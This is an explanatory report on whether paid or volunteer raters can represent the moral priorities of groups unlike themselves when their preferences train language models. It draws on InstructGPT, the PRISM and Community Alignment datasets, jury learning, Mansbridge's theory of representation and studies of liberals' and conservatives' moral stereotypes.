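# Can human raters represent the moral priorities of groups unlike themselves?

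## How ratings become a model's values, and what representing a group means

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further on judgments from people, called raters, about which of its answers are better. Most raters are paid contractors, and some are volunteers or ordinary users. They are few compared with the public that will use the model, which includes people whose religion, politics or country no rater shares. A developer who wants to fix this can recruit raters from every group concerned or ask the existing raters to judge on other people's behalf. The second option is cheaper, but it works only if people can tell what matters morally to groups they do not belong to.

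### From a pair of answers to a reward

Suppose a user asks a model whether her family should move her father to a care home. He has dementia and wants to stay in his own house, but her mother is exhausted from looking after him. The model produces two answers. Answer A starts from what children owe their parents and suggests how the siblings could share the nights so that he can stay. Answer B starts from the mother's health and her right to a life of her own, and explains how to find a good home. Both are polite, accurate and useful, so a rater has to choose between them largely on values.

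*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned such choices into a model's behaviour. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a three-step method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs, each with a winner and a loser, are called preference data. A second model, the reward model, learned from them to predict which output a labeler would favour. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and training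 pushed the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had imitated the labelers. No human judged the answers in this step, so the only guidance came from what the reward model had learned about answers like A and B.

The reward model gives every answer a single number, its reward, written r. A formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to choices:

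P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to about 88% if A's reward is higher by 2, and to about 98% if it is higher by 4. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

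If 70 of 100 raters choose A in the dementia case, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.85. The lead is the same whether every rater feels torn and would pick A seven times out of ten, or 70 raters are sure of A and 30 are just as sure of B. Training therefore uses the same reward in both cases and pushes the model towards A equally strongly.

### Three questions a rater may face

"Which answer is better?" can mean at least three things. It can mean which answer the rater prefers, and her reply is then a first-person rating. It can mean which answer better fits the written guidelines, which calls for careful reading but no opinion of her own. It can also mean which answer members of the target group, G, would prefer, where G is the people whose views the rating is meant to represent. Her reply is then a vicarious rating. The same rater might prefer answer B, find that both answers fit the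 guidelines, and guess that most people of her grandparents' generation would pick A.

The word "vicarious" comes from research on offensive language. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, define a vicarious annotation as a table of labels in which raters outside a group predict how a rater inside it would label each item. They explain that if one group has predicted other groups' labels well, a developer can recruit fewer raters from those groups, but otherwise has to recruit from all of them.

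InstructGPT's labelers were asked a mix of all three questions. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt, which meant guessing about another individual rather than a group. They also gave labelers written criteria (helpful, truthful, harmless) and rules for trading one off against another. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the instructions appealed to the labeler's own taste by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". A recorded choice of A over B therefore doesn't show which question the labeler had in mind. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's interpretation could differ from what the user intended, since labelers saw only the prompt.

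### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It wanted people "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups" and screened candidates on four criteria: how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which text was sensitive, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of outputs, how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts, and for which topics or cultural groups they said they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The soft cutoff for the first two was 75% agreement. None of the four compared a candidate's judgment with the judgments of people in the groups concerned, so the screening could not show whether the labelers had the sensitivity OpenAI wanted.

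Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen labelers and 72.4% on those in the training data. The drop is small, but the result is weak evidence about moral disagreement, because all the labelers had passed the same screening and only 1.1% of the prompts in the reward model's training data asked for a moral judgment. Most asked the model to write, brainstorm or answer something. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their labelers, to their own preferences as writers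 of the instructions, and indirectly to those of OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that these were the right people to align it to.

Paid raters are still part of the process. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* of December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says it trained Claude 4 partly on data from labeling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. ConductAtlas, a site that compares technology platforms' policies, reproduces a passage from the system card (a developer's public account of a model) for Claude Opus 4.8. According to that passage, workers from data work platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage also covers fair pay and safe workplaces, but it does not specify where the workers live or which of the three questions they answer when they select a preference.

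OpenAI's public work has focused more on the second question, that of written guidelines. Its Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that even a very capable model could not work all this out from an instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values, and somebody has to. The post describes the Spec as an account of intended behaviour, not of how the models are trained, so readers cannot tell from it how much raters' own preferences still count.

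OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's own preferences with the company's written guidelines, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and a model ranked the same answers by the Spec. People and model agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably overstates somewhat how well the Spec matches people's preferences. Participants had to read English, and, as OpenAI points out, the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so part of the agreement may come from that training. Because participants ranked answers by their own preferences, the result doesn't show whether they could have represented anyone else's.

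### Four ways to be right or wrong about a group

Moral priorities are the weights a person or group gives to moral concerns when they conflict. Nearly everybody thinks that children owe something to their parents and that a worn-out carer deserves relief. The dementia case divides people because they have to rank the two. A statement about a group's priorities can therefore be right about which concerns the group holds but badly wrong about how it ranks them.

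Suppose 60% of group G would choose answer A, compared with 45% of everyone else. A rater who estimates 90% and 20% has the direction of the difference right but exaggerates its size, from 15 points to 70. A test that checks only the direction won't detect this error.

The *spread* of views inside a group is separate from the average. Two communities might both rate the importance of family duty at 5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, everyone answers between 4 and 6. In the second, half the members answer 3 and half answer 7. Someone who reports "about 5" for both gets the averages right but misses that the second community is divided. This kind of error hides dissenters within a group, and estimating the average more carefully doesn't fix it.

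The last item is the *verdict on a single case*. Members of G may care more than others about family duty and still choose answer B once they learn that the father has begun to hit the mother, so knowing a group's general priorities does not settle how its members apply them. A rater may also get the verdict right without knowing anything about G, because almost everyone would decide the case the same way. Preference data consist only of verdicts on single cases, so direction, size and spread can reach the reward model only through many such verdicts.

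### Agreement beyond chance, and beyond one's own opinion

To score a rater's verdicts, researchers usually count how often they match those of the target group. Raw counts mislead when one answer is common. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa. Take 100 pairs of answers, and set one rater's vicarious labels against the choice of G's majority:

| | G's majority chose A | G's majority chose B | Total |
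|---|---|---|---|
| Rater predicted A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater predicted B | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The rater is right on 60 + 20 = 80 pairs, an agreement of 0.80. Someone who wrote down A for 70 pairs and B for 30 at random would, on average, have an agreement of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is the rater's improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. A rater who predicted A every time would have a raw agreement of 70% but a kappa of 0.

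Kappa does not correct for similarity between a rater's own views and the group's. People share many moral judgments across group lines, so a rater who ignores the question about G and gives her own opinion will often match G anyway. The rate at which raters' own views match the target group's is the own-view baseline, and a vicarious rating is useful only if it does better. Suppose our rater's own preferences match G's majority on 78 of the 100 pairs. Her score of 80 is then only two pairs better than her own opinions would have scored. She may have corrected 12 of the 22 pairs on which she differs from G and gotten 10 wrong on which she had agreed with it. If her own preferences had matched on 85, asking her to think about G would have made the labels worse. Studies that report accuracy without this baseline cannot distinguish insight into a group from similarity to it.

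Disagreement within groups also puts an upper limit on how well ratings can represent a group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany give first-person ratings of model answers to gender-related prompts. Raters of the same answer gave differing scores in 85.3% of cases, but that figure counts even a 4 against a 5 on a five-point scale as a difference. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that corrects for chance agreement and handles any number of raters, is more informative. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, a real difference between groups, yet alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 among women and also 0.38 among men. Across the political and ethnic groups they examined, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44.

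Because members of a group differ so much, even a perfect outside judge will often seem wrong. If 80% of G prefer answer A, two members picked at random agree 68% of the time. An outsider who correctly predicts the majority's choice agrees with a random member 80% of the time and with the majority 100% of the time. An equally skilled rater's score therefore depends on whether a study compares raters with individual members or with the group's majority.

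### What a model is supposed to do with the disagreement

How much of this accuracy a developer needs depends on what the model is for. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make AI systems reflect or serve the differing values of many people instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three aims for it, and later work has largely kept this scheme.

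Under the first, *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. In the dementia case, the model would present both the argument for keeping the father at home and the argument for the care home. This requires knowing which positions have real support, but not how many people hold each. The typical failures are leaving out a view that a minority sincerely holds and giving a fringe view equal weight. Current models are uneven in presenting multiple views. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of its test cases through the programming interface, and in 60.2% on its consumer site, where it has standing instructions to engage even-handedly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning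 for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train a single small model directly to present the range of views.

*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can take up one specified perspective, such as a religious tradition or a political school, and answer faithfully from within it. Direction and single-case verdicts matter most here, since the user wants to know how that perspective bears on this father and this mother. Size matters too, because a model that has learned an exaggerated picture of a group will give users a caricature. Sorensen and colleagues warn of stereotyping when the perspective is defined too broadly. Sources disagree about whether adapting to an individual user counts as steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language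 Models*, treat it separately because predicting what one person likes does not show that a system represents the disagreements of a population. Their distinction seems better for judgments about groups, because a rater who knows one member of G very well has learned little about G's spread.

The most demanding aim is *distributional pluralism*, where the model gives each answer as often as the reference population would. If 60% of G favour A, then 60% of the model's answers should favour A when it stands in for G. Both size and spread have to be numerically right. This aim suits simulated surveys better than advice, and a model that matches a population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. *VITAL* (2025), a set of test questions about health, scores a model's Overton pluralism by the share of relevant values that its answer covers, its steerability by whether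 the answer keeps to the assigned perspective, and its distributional pluralism by the distance between the predicted and actual shares of opinion.

A good score on the last test can hide large errors about individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that swaps these figures correctly predicts 50% for the whole population but is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group. The example is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to human raters, so any claim to represent people has to specify which people and at what level. Wu and Bodhwani also sorted the 29 published papers that met their criteria by aim and by whose views served as the standard. Several tested whether models can be steered to a subgroup's views or match its distribution of opinion, but none tested whether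 a model covers the range of views within a subgroup.

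## Three positions on who can speak for a group

A developer who wants to know how elderly Catholics or young Nigerians would judge the two dementia answers could ask well-informed raters who belong to neither group, recruit members and ask for their own views, or collect ratings from some members and use a statistical model to predict the rest. The developer could also combine these methods, but each has defenders who think the others leave out something important, and much of their disagreement is about facts.

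### Informed raters can stand in

The case for outside raters starts from how much people have in common. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to describe their values in their own words, and honesty, hard work and empathy were common answers. A rater can therefore assume that people she has never met dislike being lied to and want good care for their parents, and for most requests to a chatbot she needs to know little more than that.

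People who share these values may still rank them differently, as in the dementia case, but ordinary people have some idea of how the rankings differ. An American doesn't have to be an evangelical Christian to know that evangelicals are more likely than other Americans to oppose abortion. She may get the size of the difference wrong, but to label preference data she only has to pick an answer, not estimate a percentage. If she thinks 90% of a group would choose answer A when only 60% would, she still labels the pair as the group's majority would. Her errors matter more when a group is almost evenly split, because a small one can change the label, and when a developer needs the percentages themselves.

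Recruiting group members for every task is impractical. Five age bands, two genders, six ethnic groups, five religions and three political leanings make 900 combinations. With ten raters from each, a developer would need 9,000 judgments on a single prompt, and almost 300 million to cover the 33,000 or so prompts that InstructGPT's labelers ranked. Even ten raters are too few to measure a group's opinion well. If 60% of the group favours answer A, an estimate from ten randomly chosen members has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

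Societies also trust people to judge for others when much more is at stake. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Courts appoint guardians for adults who can't make their own decisions, and legislators vote on behalf of constituents whose lives are very different from their own. Relatives and politicians make mistakes about the people they speak for, but few people think the practice should end.

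The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, explains how legislators can represent groups they don't belong to. Suppose left-handed people have an interest that conflicts with everyone else's. A right-handed legislator can learn much about their perspective by reading, talking to them and living with them. If ignoring them would lose him enough votes at the next election, he also has a reason to vote as they would want. Raters can learn in the same ways, but they don't face elections. A group can't dismiss a rater who misjudges it, and its members will usually never find out that she spoke for them. The case for using outside raters therefore depends on finding some other check on their judgments.

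Pandita and colleagues take one position, that a developer can recruit fewer members of a group only if outsiders predict its labels well. If one group of outsiders fails this test, the developer can try another before resorting to recruiting from every group. For American raters of political comments, they suggest that political independents could approximate the views of both Democrats and Republicans, so a developer with a small budget might hire slightly more independents.

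Some offensive messages are "dog whistles", which their targets recognise but most other people don't notice. Pandita and colleagues warn that a developer who expects such messages should not cut back on raters from the targeted group, however well independents do on average. They leave open how many raters from each group a developer needs per item.

This conditional argument is the most defensible version of the position because outsiders must pass a test, rather than being trusted simply because they are informed. However, the test requires first-person ratings from the group that the outsiders are supposed to replace, and its results apply only to the kind of material tested. Raters who can predict which insults will offend a group may still misjudge how its members would weigh a father's wishes against a mother's health.

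### Members have to be asked

Mansbridge answers the question in her title with a contingent yes. She calls someone who shares a group's background and typical experiences its *descriptive representative*. This covers more than visible traits such as skin colour, so a former farmer is in that respect a descriptive representative of farmers. Her argument depends on distinguishing two jobs of a legislature. When interests are known and conflict, it counts votes, and who casts them matters little as long as each group's interests get their due weight. When legislators are still working out what is at stake, they deliberate, and shared experience becomes much more valuable. Mansbridge thinks it improves deliberation most in two situations.

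Distrust between groups can make it harder for outsiders to speak for a group. A history of domination tends to make the dominant group inattentive and the dominated group wary, so outsiders learn less from talking to the dominated group's members. Mansbridge cites research by Claudine Gay showing that African Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was also African American. A similar study by Elizabeth Haynes found no such effect among women represented by women, so distrust is not equally strong between all groups.

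Mansbridge's main example is nevertheless about women. In 1970, Senator Birch Bayh suggested new wording for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed US constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. The amendment's supporters rejected the wording as too weak. They distrusted Bayh, partly because one of his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks they might have accepted the wording from a woman senator, and that the amendment would then probably have passed. That is speculation, but it illustrates how goodwill and expertise can fail if people don't trust the person offering them.

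The other situation arises when a group's interests are what Mansbridge calls *uncrystallized*: the issue is new, parties have no position on it, and members may not yet have put their views into words. In 1993, Senator Jesse Helms used an amendment to an unrelated bill to try to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes that the amendment failed. No voter could have asked her about the patent during her campaign. Mansbridge argues that Moseley-Braun's experience made her more likely than even the most progressive white senator to notice the flag and think it important.

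Chatbots raise many new moral questions, such as whether a model should imitate a widow's dead husband if she asks it to. Many religious communities have had little reason to form a view on this, so an outside rater has no established view to look up or remember, while a member of the community can at least report her own reaction.

Mansbridge also describes how legislators often decide in practice, and her account makes them a weaker precedent for outside raters. An Illinois legislator told her that he knew what his rural constituents thought about the Equal Rights Amendment because they "were brought up the same way that I am". He consulted his own views and relied on his similarity to his voters rather than estimating theirs, so he was giving what this report calls a first-person rating. This works only to the extent that the legislator resembles the people he represents.

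One person could in principle bring a group's perspective into a discussion, but Mansbridge argues that in practice a group needs more than one. This is because members develop ideas together, may not voice an unpopular view alone, have to cover many committees, and, most importantly, disagree with one another. Her examples include two Black members of Congress, William Gray and George Crockett. Gray declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee. Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. She thinks Congress represented African Americans better with both men than it would have with only one.

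### What representation by members costs

Mansbridge argues that a group needs a voice in deliberation when its perspective bears on the decision, as that of left-handers does on the design of surgical instruments. This is her reply to critics, who often ask whether left-handers and redheads would need their own representatives too. To decide which groups deserve special efforts at representation, she asks whether the existing selection process keeps their numbers down, whether members consider themselves able to represent their group, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately made it hard for them to do so. A developer could ask similar questions about its rater pool. If it recruits through an English-language freelancing site, for example, it will miss whole communities for reasons unrelated to their ability to judge an answer.

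Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback is *essentialism*, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity that nobody else has. Anyone who says that only women can represent women implies that any woman can speak for all women, and that women can't represent men. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, an introduction to later essays on her argument, says that researchers who endorse the principle risk treating all women as alike, while those who reject it may help men keep their dominance.

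Other drawbacks are smaller or depend on the setting. Mansbridge expects that a country choosing its legislators by lot would lose some political talent, but she thinks the loss is negligible when parties or voters choose among qualified members of a group. Institutions built around groups may weaken national unity. Drawing districts so that Black candidates can win may reduce Black voters' influence in neighbouring districts. Voters may also watch a representative less closely because she looks like them. A similar risk arises in rating work, where a developer could cite the diversity of its raters as proof of representation without checking what the model learned from them.

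In *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, Mansbridge (2015) adds that focusing on legislators' backgrounds can distract citizens from whether those legislators are able and willing to promote good policies. She still supports representation by members, despite its drawbacks, where history makes it especially valuable. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) repeats that the effort to secure such representation should vary with the need for it.

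Part of her case is unrelated to accuracy. Where people have long treated a group as unfit to rule, seeing its members in office can change that belief, and it can strengthen the group's attachment to the political system. Kirk and colleagues make a related point about training data, describing participation as a matter of justice. On this view, a developer that predicted a group's judgments perfectly without consulting anyone in it would still have done something wrong. The studies of accuracy in later sections can't settle that objection, though they can show how much accuracy a developer would gain or lose by consulting the group.

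### Knowledge that comes from a social position

Standpoint theory in philosophy offers a further argument for asking members. It holds that people in some social positions, particularly subordinate ones, are better placed to notice certain facts because they have to deal with them. In the dementia case, answer A suggests that the siblings share the nights. A woman from a community where sons' wives do most of the nursing may see at once that the wives would be the ones losing sleep, while someone from elsewhere may see only a fair division of work.

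The idea has already influenced the design of AI systems. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments than the general public, so a developer may want to give their ratings of such comments more weight. Dog whistles are probably the clearest case, since a rater who doesn't recognise an insult can't predict that it will offend.

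A strong version of this argument holds that outsiders can never acquire the knowledge members have. A weaker version holds only that members notice things sooner, and that outsiders can often understand them once someone explains. Mansbridge's evidence favours the weaker version, because Moseley-Braun's colleagues changed their votes after hearing her. If the weaker version is right, a developer could use members' explanations to improve outsiders' judgments, and a study could test whether the improvement lasts.

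### Two datasets of members' own ratings

Researchers have built large public datasets by asking people for their own views. For one of these, PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. One sample from the UK and one from the US matched simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and the other participants came from 33 studies in other countries. After a survey about their background and values, participants each held about six conversations with language models. Two were about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants scored the answers on a slider, without guidelines on what made an answer good.

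*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) goes further with Community Alignment, a dataset collected by Meta. Its annotators chose the best of four answers to the researchers' prompts and to prompts of their own. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
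| Pay | £9 an hour | $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education |
| Task | Score up to four answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | Choose the best of four answers |
| Size | 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English |
| Conversations per person (median) | 6 | 26 |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so participants' pay came to roughly £16,000 in total. Asking members is therefore affordable when a developer needs a sample of their views rather than a judgment on every prompt. The last row of the table matters for measuring disagreement within groups. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset rarely shows how two people judged the same answers. Community Alignment does, but with ten people per prompt, a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators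 would contribute about one, which is usually too few to show disagreement within that group.

PRISM also gives some evidence that the choice of raters matters. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels of participants, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well other participants liked that model. The US sample as a whole liked the models picked by panels of 100 white Americans at least as much as those picked by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off with the white panels' choices. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this harm. However, participants rated the models on their own behalf, so the simulation doesn't show what white participants would have chosen if asked to consider everyone else.

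Asking the right people is not enough if none of the answers they can choose from expresses what they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but they can't choose one if all the answers are secular. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of those preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that favoured traditional values, or none that favoured economic and physical security.

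They asked one model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values, with an AI judge in place of human raters. Models trained on ordinary answers beat their original versions about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70 to 90% of the time. The available answers also limit outside raters, since a rater who knows exactly what a religious group would prefer can't record it by choosing between two secular answers.

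Both datasets represent whole groups imperfectly. PRISM participants are English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. Community Alignment covers five countries, and its balanced subsets match the population on age, gender and ethnicity but not on religion or politics. Kirk and colleagues also concede that participation in PRISM is "thin", since the people who give feedback don't usually share in the profits from it. Neither project asked participants to predict another group's answers, but the datasets record what members think, so they could be used to check outsiders' predictions.

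### A model can predict the group from some of its members

Those who favour prediction agree that a developer has to start from members' own ratings. Wu and Bodhwani insist that a label such as a country or an age group can define whose views count, but only observations of people can establish what those views are. However, supporters of prediction deny that a developer needs new ratings for every new case. Given someone's judgments of 20 comments, a model may be able to predict her judgments of the next thousand.

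Jury learning, the system built by Gordon and colleagues, applies this idea to identifying toxic comments on social media. Developers usually train a system for this task on the majority's label for each comment, so it learns to reproduce the opinion of the largest group of raters. Jury learning keeps each rater's labels separate until someone has decided whose opinion should count.

Its first step is to model each rater. Gordon and colleagues used a public dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each comment, and each person rated at least 20 comments and gave details such as gender, race, age and politics. The model learns from the text of the comment, the rater's groups and the rater's past ratings, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. A conservative woman's predicted score for a new comment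 therefore depends on how she rated similar comments and on how other women and other conservatives rated them.

The developer next chooses the composition of a jury, usually with 12 seats. The developer might reserve six seats for women and six for men, or vary the seats by subject, so that a comment about Black women gets a jury with more Black women. The system then randomly selects real raters from the dataset who fit the seats, predicts each one's score and averages the 12 predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result. It also reports the share of juries that agreed, for example that 85% would call the comment toxic. Using the median limits the effect of bad predictions for a few jurors, but not of an error that affects most of them.

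A jury's composition can change its verdict. Suppose the model predicts an average score of 0.8 from members of group X and 1.4 from members of group Y, and the system calls a comment toxic if the jury's average is above 1. A jury with ten members of X and two of Y averages (10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.4) / 12 = 0.9, so the comment stays up. With seven and five, the average is 1.05 and the verdict changes. The system can automatically search for the smallest change in composition that reverses the verdict, so a developer can see how close the decision was and which jurors would have changed it.

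Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 5,000 comments that the model had not seen. A standard system, which gives every rater the same prediction, was off by 0.90 points on average. A version that used only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, and the full version, which also used information about the individual raters, was off by 0.61. Most of the improvement came from information about the individual rather than the demographic group. This result supports modelling individuals and is a reason for caution when people or models judge from group membership alone.

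The improvement was largest for the groups on which the standard system had done worst. The standard system's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, and the full version reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62. On 550 comments with ten raters each, the full version's predictions of the panel's average score were off by 0.27 points on average, compared with 0.41 for the standard system.

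These results are evidence that the model can predict ratings by people whose earlier ratings it was trained on, but they are weaker evidence for groups with few raters in the data. For example, only 54 of the 11,262 people in the test set were Hispanic, male and conservative. For small groups, the model has to rely more on ratings from similar people, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it can rely on them too much and erase what is distinctive about the group. The same could happen to a dissenter whose few ratings look like those of her group. A model that predicts toxicity scores well also may not predict moral priorities well.

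Even if the predictions were perfect, someone would still have to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to choose juries. Compared with the dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The moderators' choices reflect their views about who deserves a say, and ratings could not have supplied those views.

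### Where the positions part on the facts

Much of the case for outside raters depends on how large their errors are. Nobody claims that informed raters are perfect, and an exaggerated view of a group does little harm if it leaves the verdict unchanged. The case would fail if their predictions were no better than the own-view baseline.

The errors people make in surveys may also differ from the errors they make as raters. Surveys often ask people to estimate what percentage of a group holds some opinion, while raters compare two texts. Comparing texts might be easier, since raters only have to judge which one the group would prefer, or it might be harder, because raters work quickly and the moral disagreement may lie in a single phrase.

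Supporters of outside raters can accept large errors as long as training, feedback or averaging removes them. Averaging helps when different raters make different mistakes. If every rater overestimates a group's support for answer A by 20 points, the average of a thousand guesses will still be 20 points too high.

The case for asking members rests partly on the factual assumption that those who take part resemble those who don't. People who sign up for online rating work could differ from the rest of their community in age, education or devoutness, so a member's sincere report of her own view may not be typical of the group. She can also be wrong about what her group thinks, if a developer asks her that.

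In prediction, a model has to do better than people who have the same information. Comparing a model trained on thousands of a group's ratings with outsiders who have seen none would mostly show the value of the ratings. The number of ratings the model needs matters just as much. If it needs several thousand from a small religious community before it outperforms a well-read outsider, the developer will already have had to ask a large part of that community.

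## How accurately people judge the moral values of political opponents

American politics is convenient for measuring how wrong outsiders are about a group's morality. Liberals and conservatives are easy to recruit and will answer the same questionnaire, so researchers can compare what people think each side believes with what that side says it believes. Most Americans also hear a lot about both sides, so they are fairly similar to the informed raters a developer might hire.

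### One questionnaire, answered three ways

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which proposes five basic kinds of moral concern:

- Harm: compassion and care for those who suffer
- Fairness: justice, rights and equal treatment
- Ingroup: loyalty to one's own group or country
- Authority: respect for tradition and social order
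- Purity: moral disgust, and the idea that the body is a temple

Harm and Fairness mostly protect individuals, while Ingroup, Authority and Purity bind people into groups. Earlier research had found that liberals endorse Harm and Fairness more than conservatives do, and that conservatives endorse the other three more.

The questionnaire has two parts. In one, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as "whether or not someone did something disgusting". In the other, they rate their agreement with statements such as "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself". Both parts use a six-point scale.

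The participants were 2,212 American visitors to Project Implicit, a psychology research website: 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. People could answer each part as themselves, as "a typical liberal" or as "a typical conservative". This made six possible questionnaires, and each participant completed four, chosen at random. Graham and colleagues could check the vicarious ratings, those given on behalf of a typical liberal or conservative, against first-person ratings from actual liberals and conservatives.

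Participants underestimated the relevance of Harm to both liberals and conservatives, but their error was about four times as large for conservatives. Participants answering as a typical conservative averaged 2.46, while conservatives themselves averaged 3.43. For liberals, the guess was 3.77 and the real average was 4.00. Participants therefore guessed that the two sides were 1.31 points apart, about 2.3 times the real gap of 0.57.

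Average scores in the relevance part of the questionnaire were:

| Concern | Guess for a typical liberal | Liberals' own answers | Guess for a typical conservative | Conservatives' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 3.77 | 4.00 | 2.46 | 3.43 |
| Fairness | 3.87 | 3.78 | 2.29 | 3.11 |
| Ingroup | 2.53 | 2.60 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Authority | 2.36 | 2.44 | 3.41 | 2.88 |
| Purity | 2.06 | 2.33 | 3.38 | 3.02 |

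Participants got the direction of the difference between the sides right for all five concerns, in both parts of the questionnaire, but always exaggerated its size. Across all of Graham and colleagues' comparisons, the guessed gap averaged 1.41 points and the real gap 0.57. Even the strongest liberals and the strongest conservatives were only 0.98 points apart on average.

People on the same side differ a lot, so an error of this size changes what one should expect when comparing one liberal with one conservative. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Graham and colleagues measured, there is about a 68% chance that a randomly chosen liberal rates Harm as more relevant than a randomly chosen conservative does. Someone who believed the guessed gap would put that chance at about 85%.

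### The right direction but the wrong order

The last two columns of the table show that participants misjudged how conservatives rank the five concerns, an error that a comparison between liberals and conservatives would miss. Conservatives rated Harm as most relevant and Fairness second, but participants thought conservatives would rate these two lowest. Participants knew that conservatives care less about Harm than liberals do, and apparently concluded that conservatives care less about Harm than about the other concerns.

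This matters because raters have to judge how a group ranks its own concerns. The result is less clear in the other part of the questionnaire, where participants correctly guessed that conservatives' highest average would be for Authority. The ranking also depends on which statements represent each concern, because people agree less with strongly worded statements than with mild ones. Still, participants guessed that Fairness would come last in this part too, and it came second, narrowly ahead of Purity.

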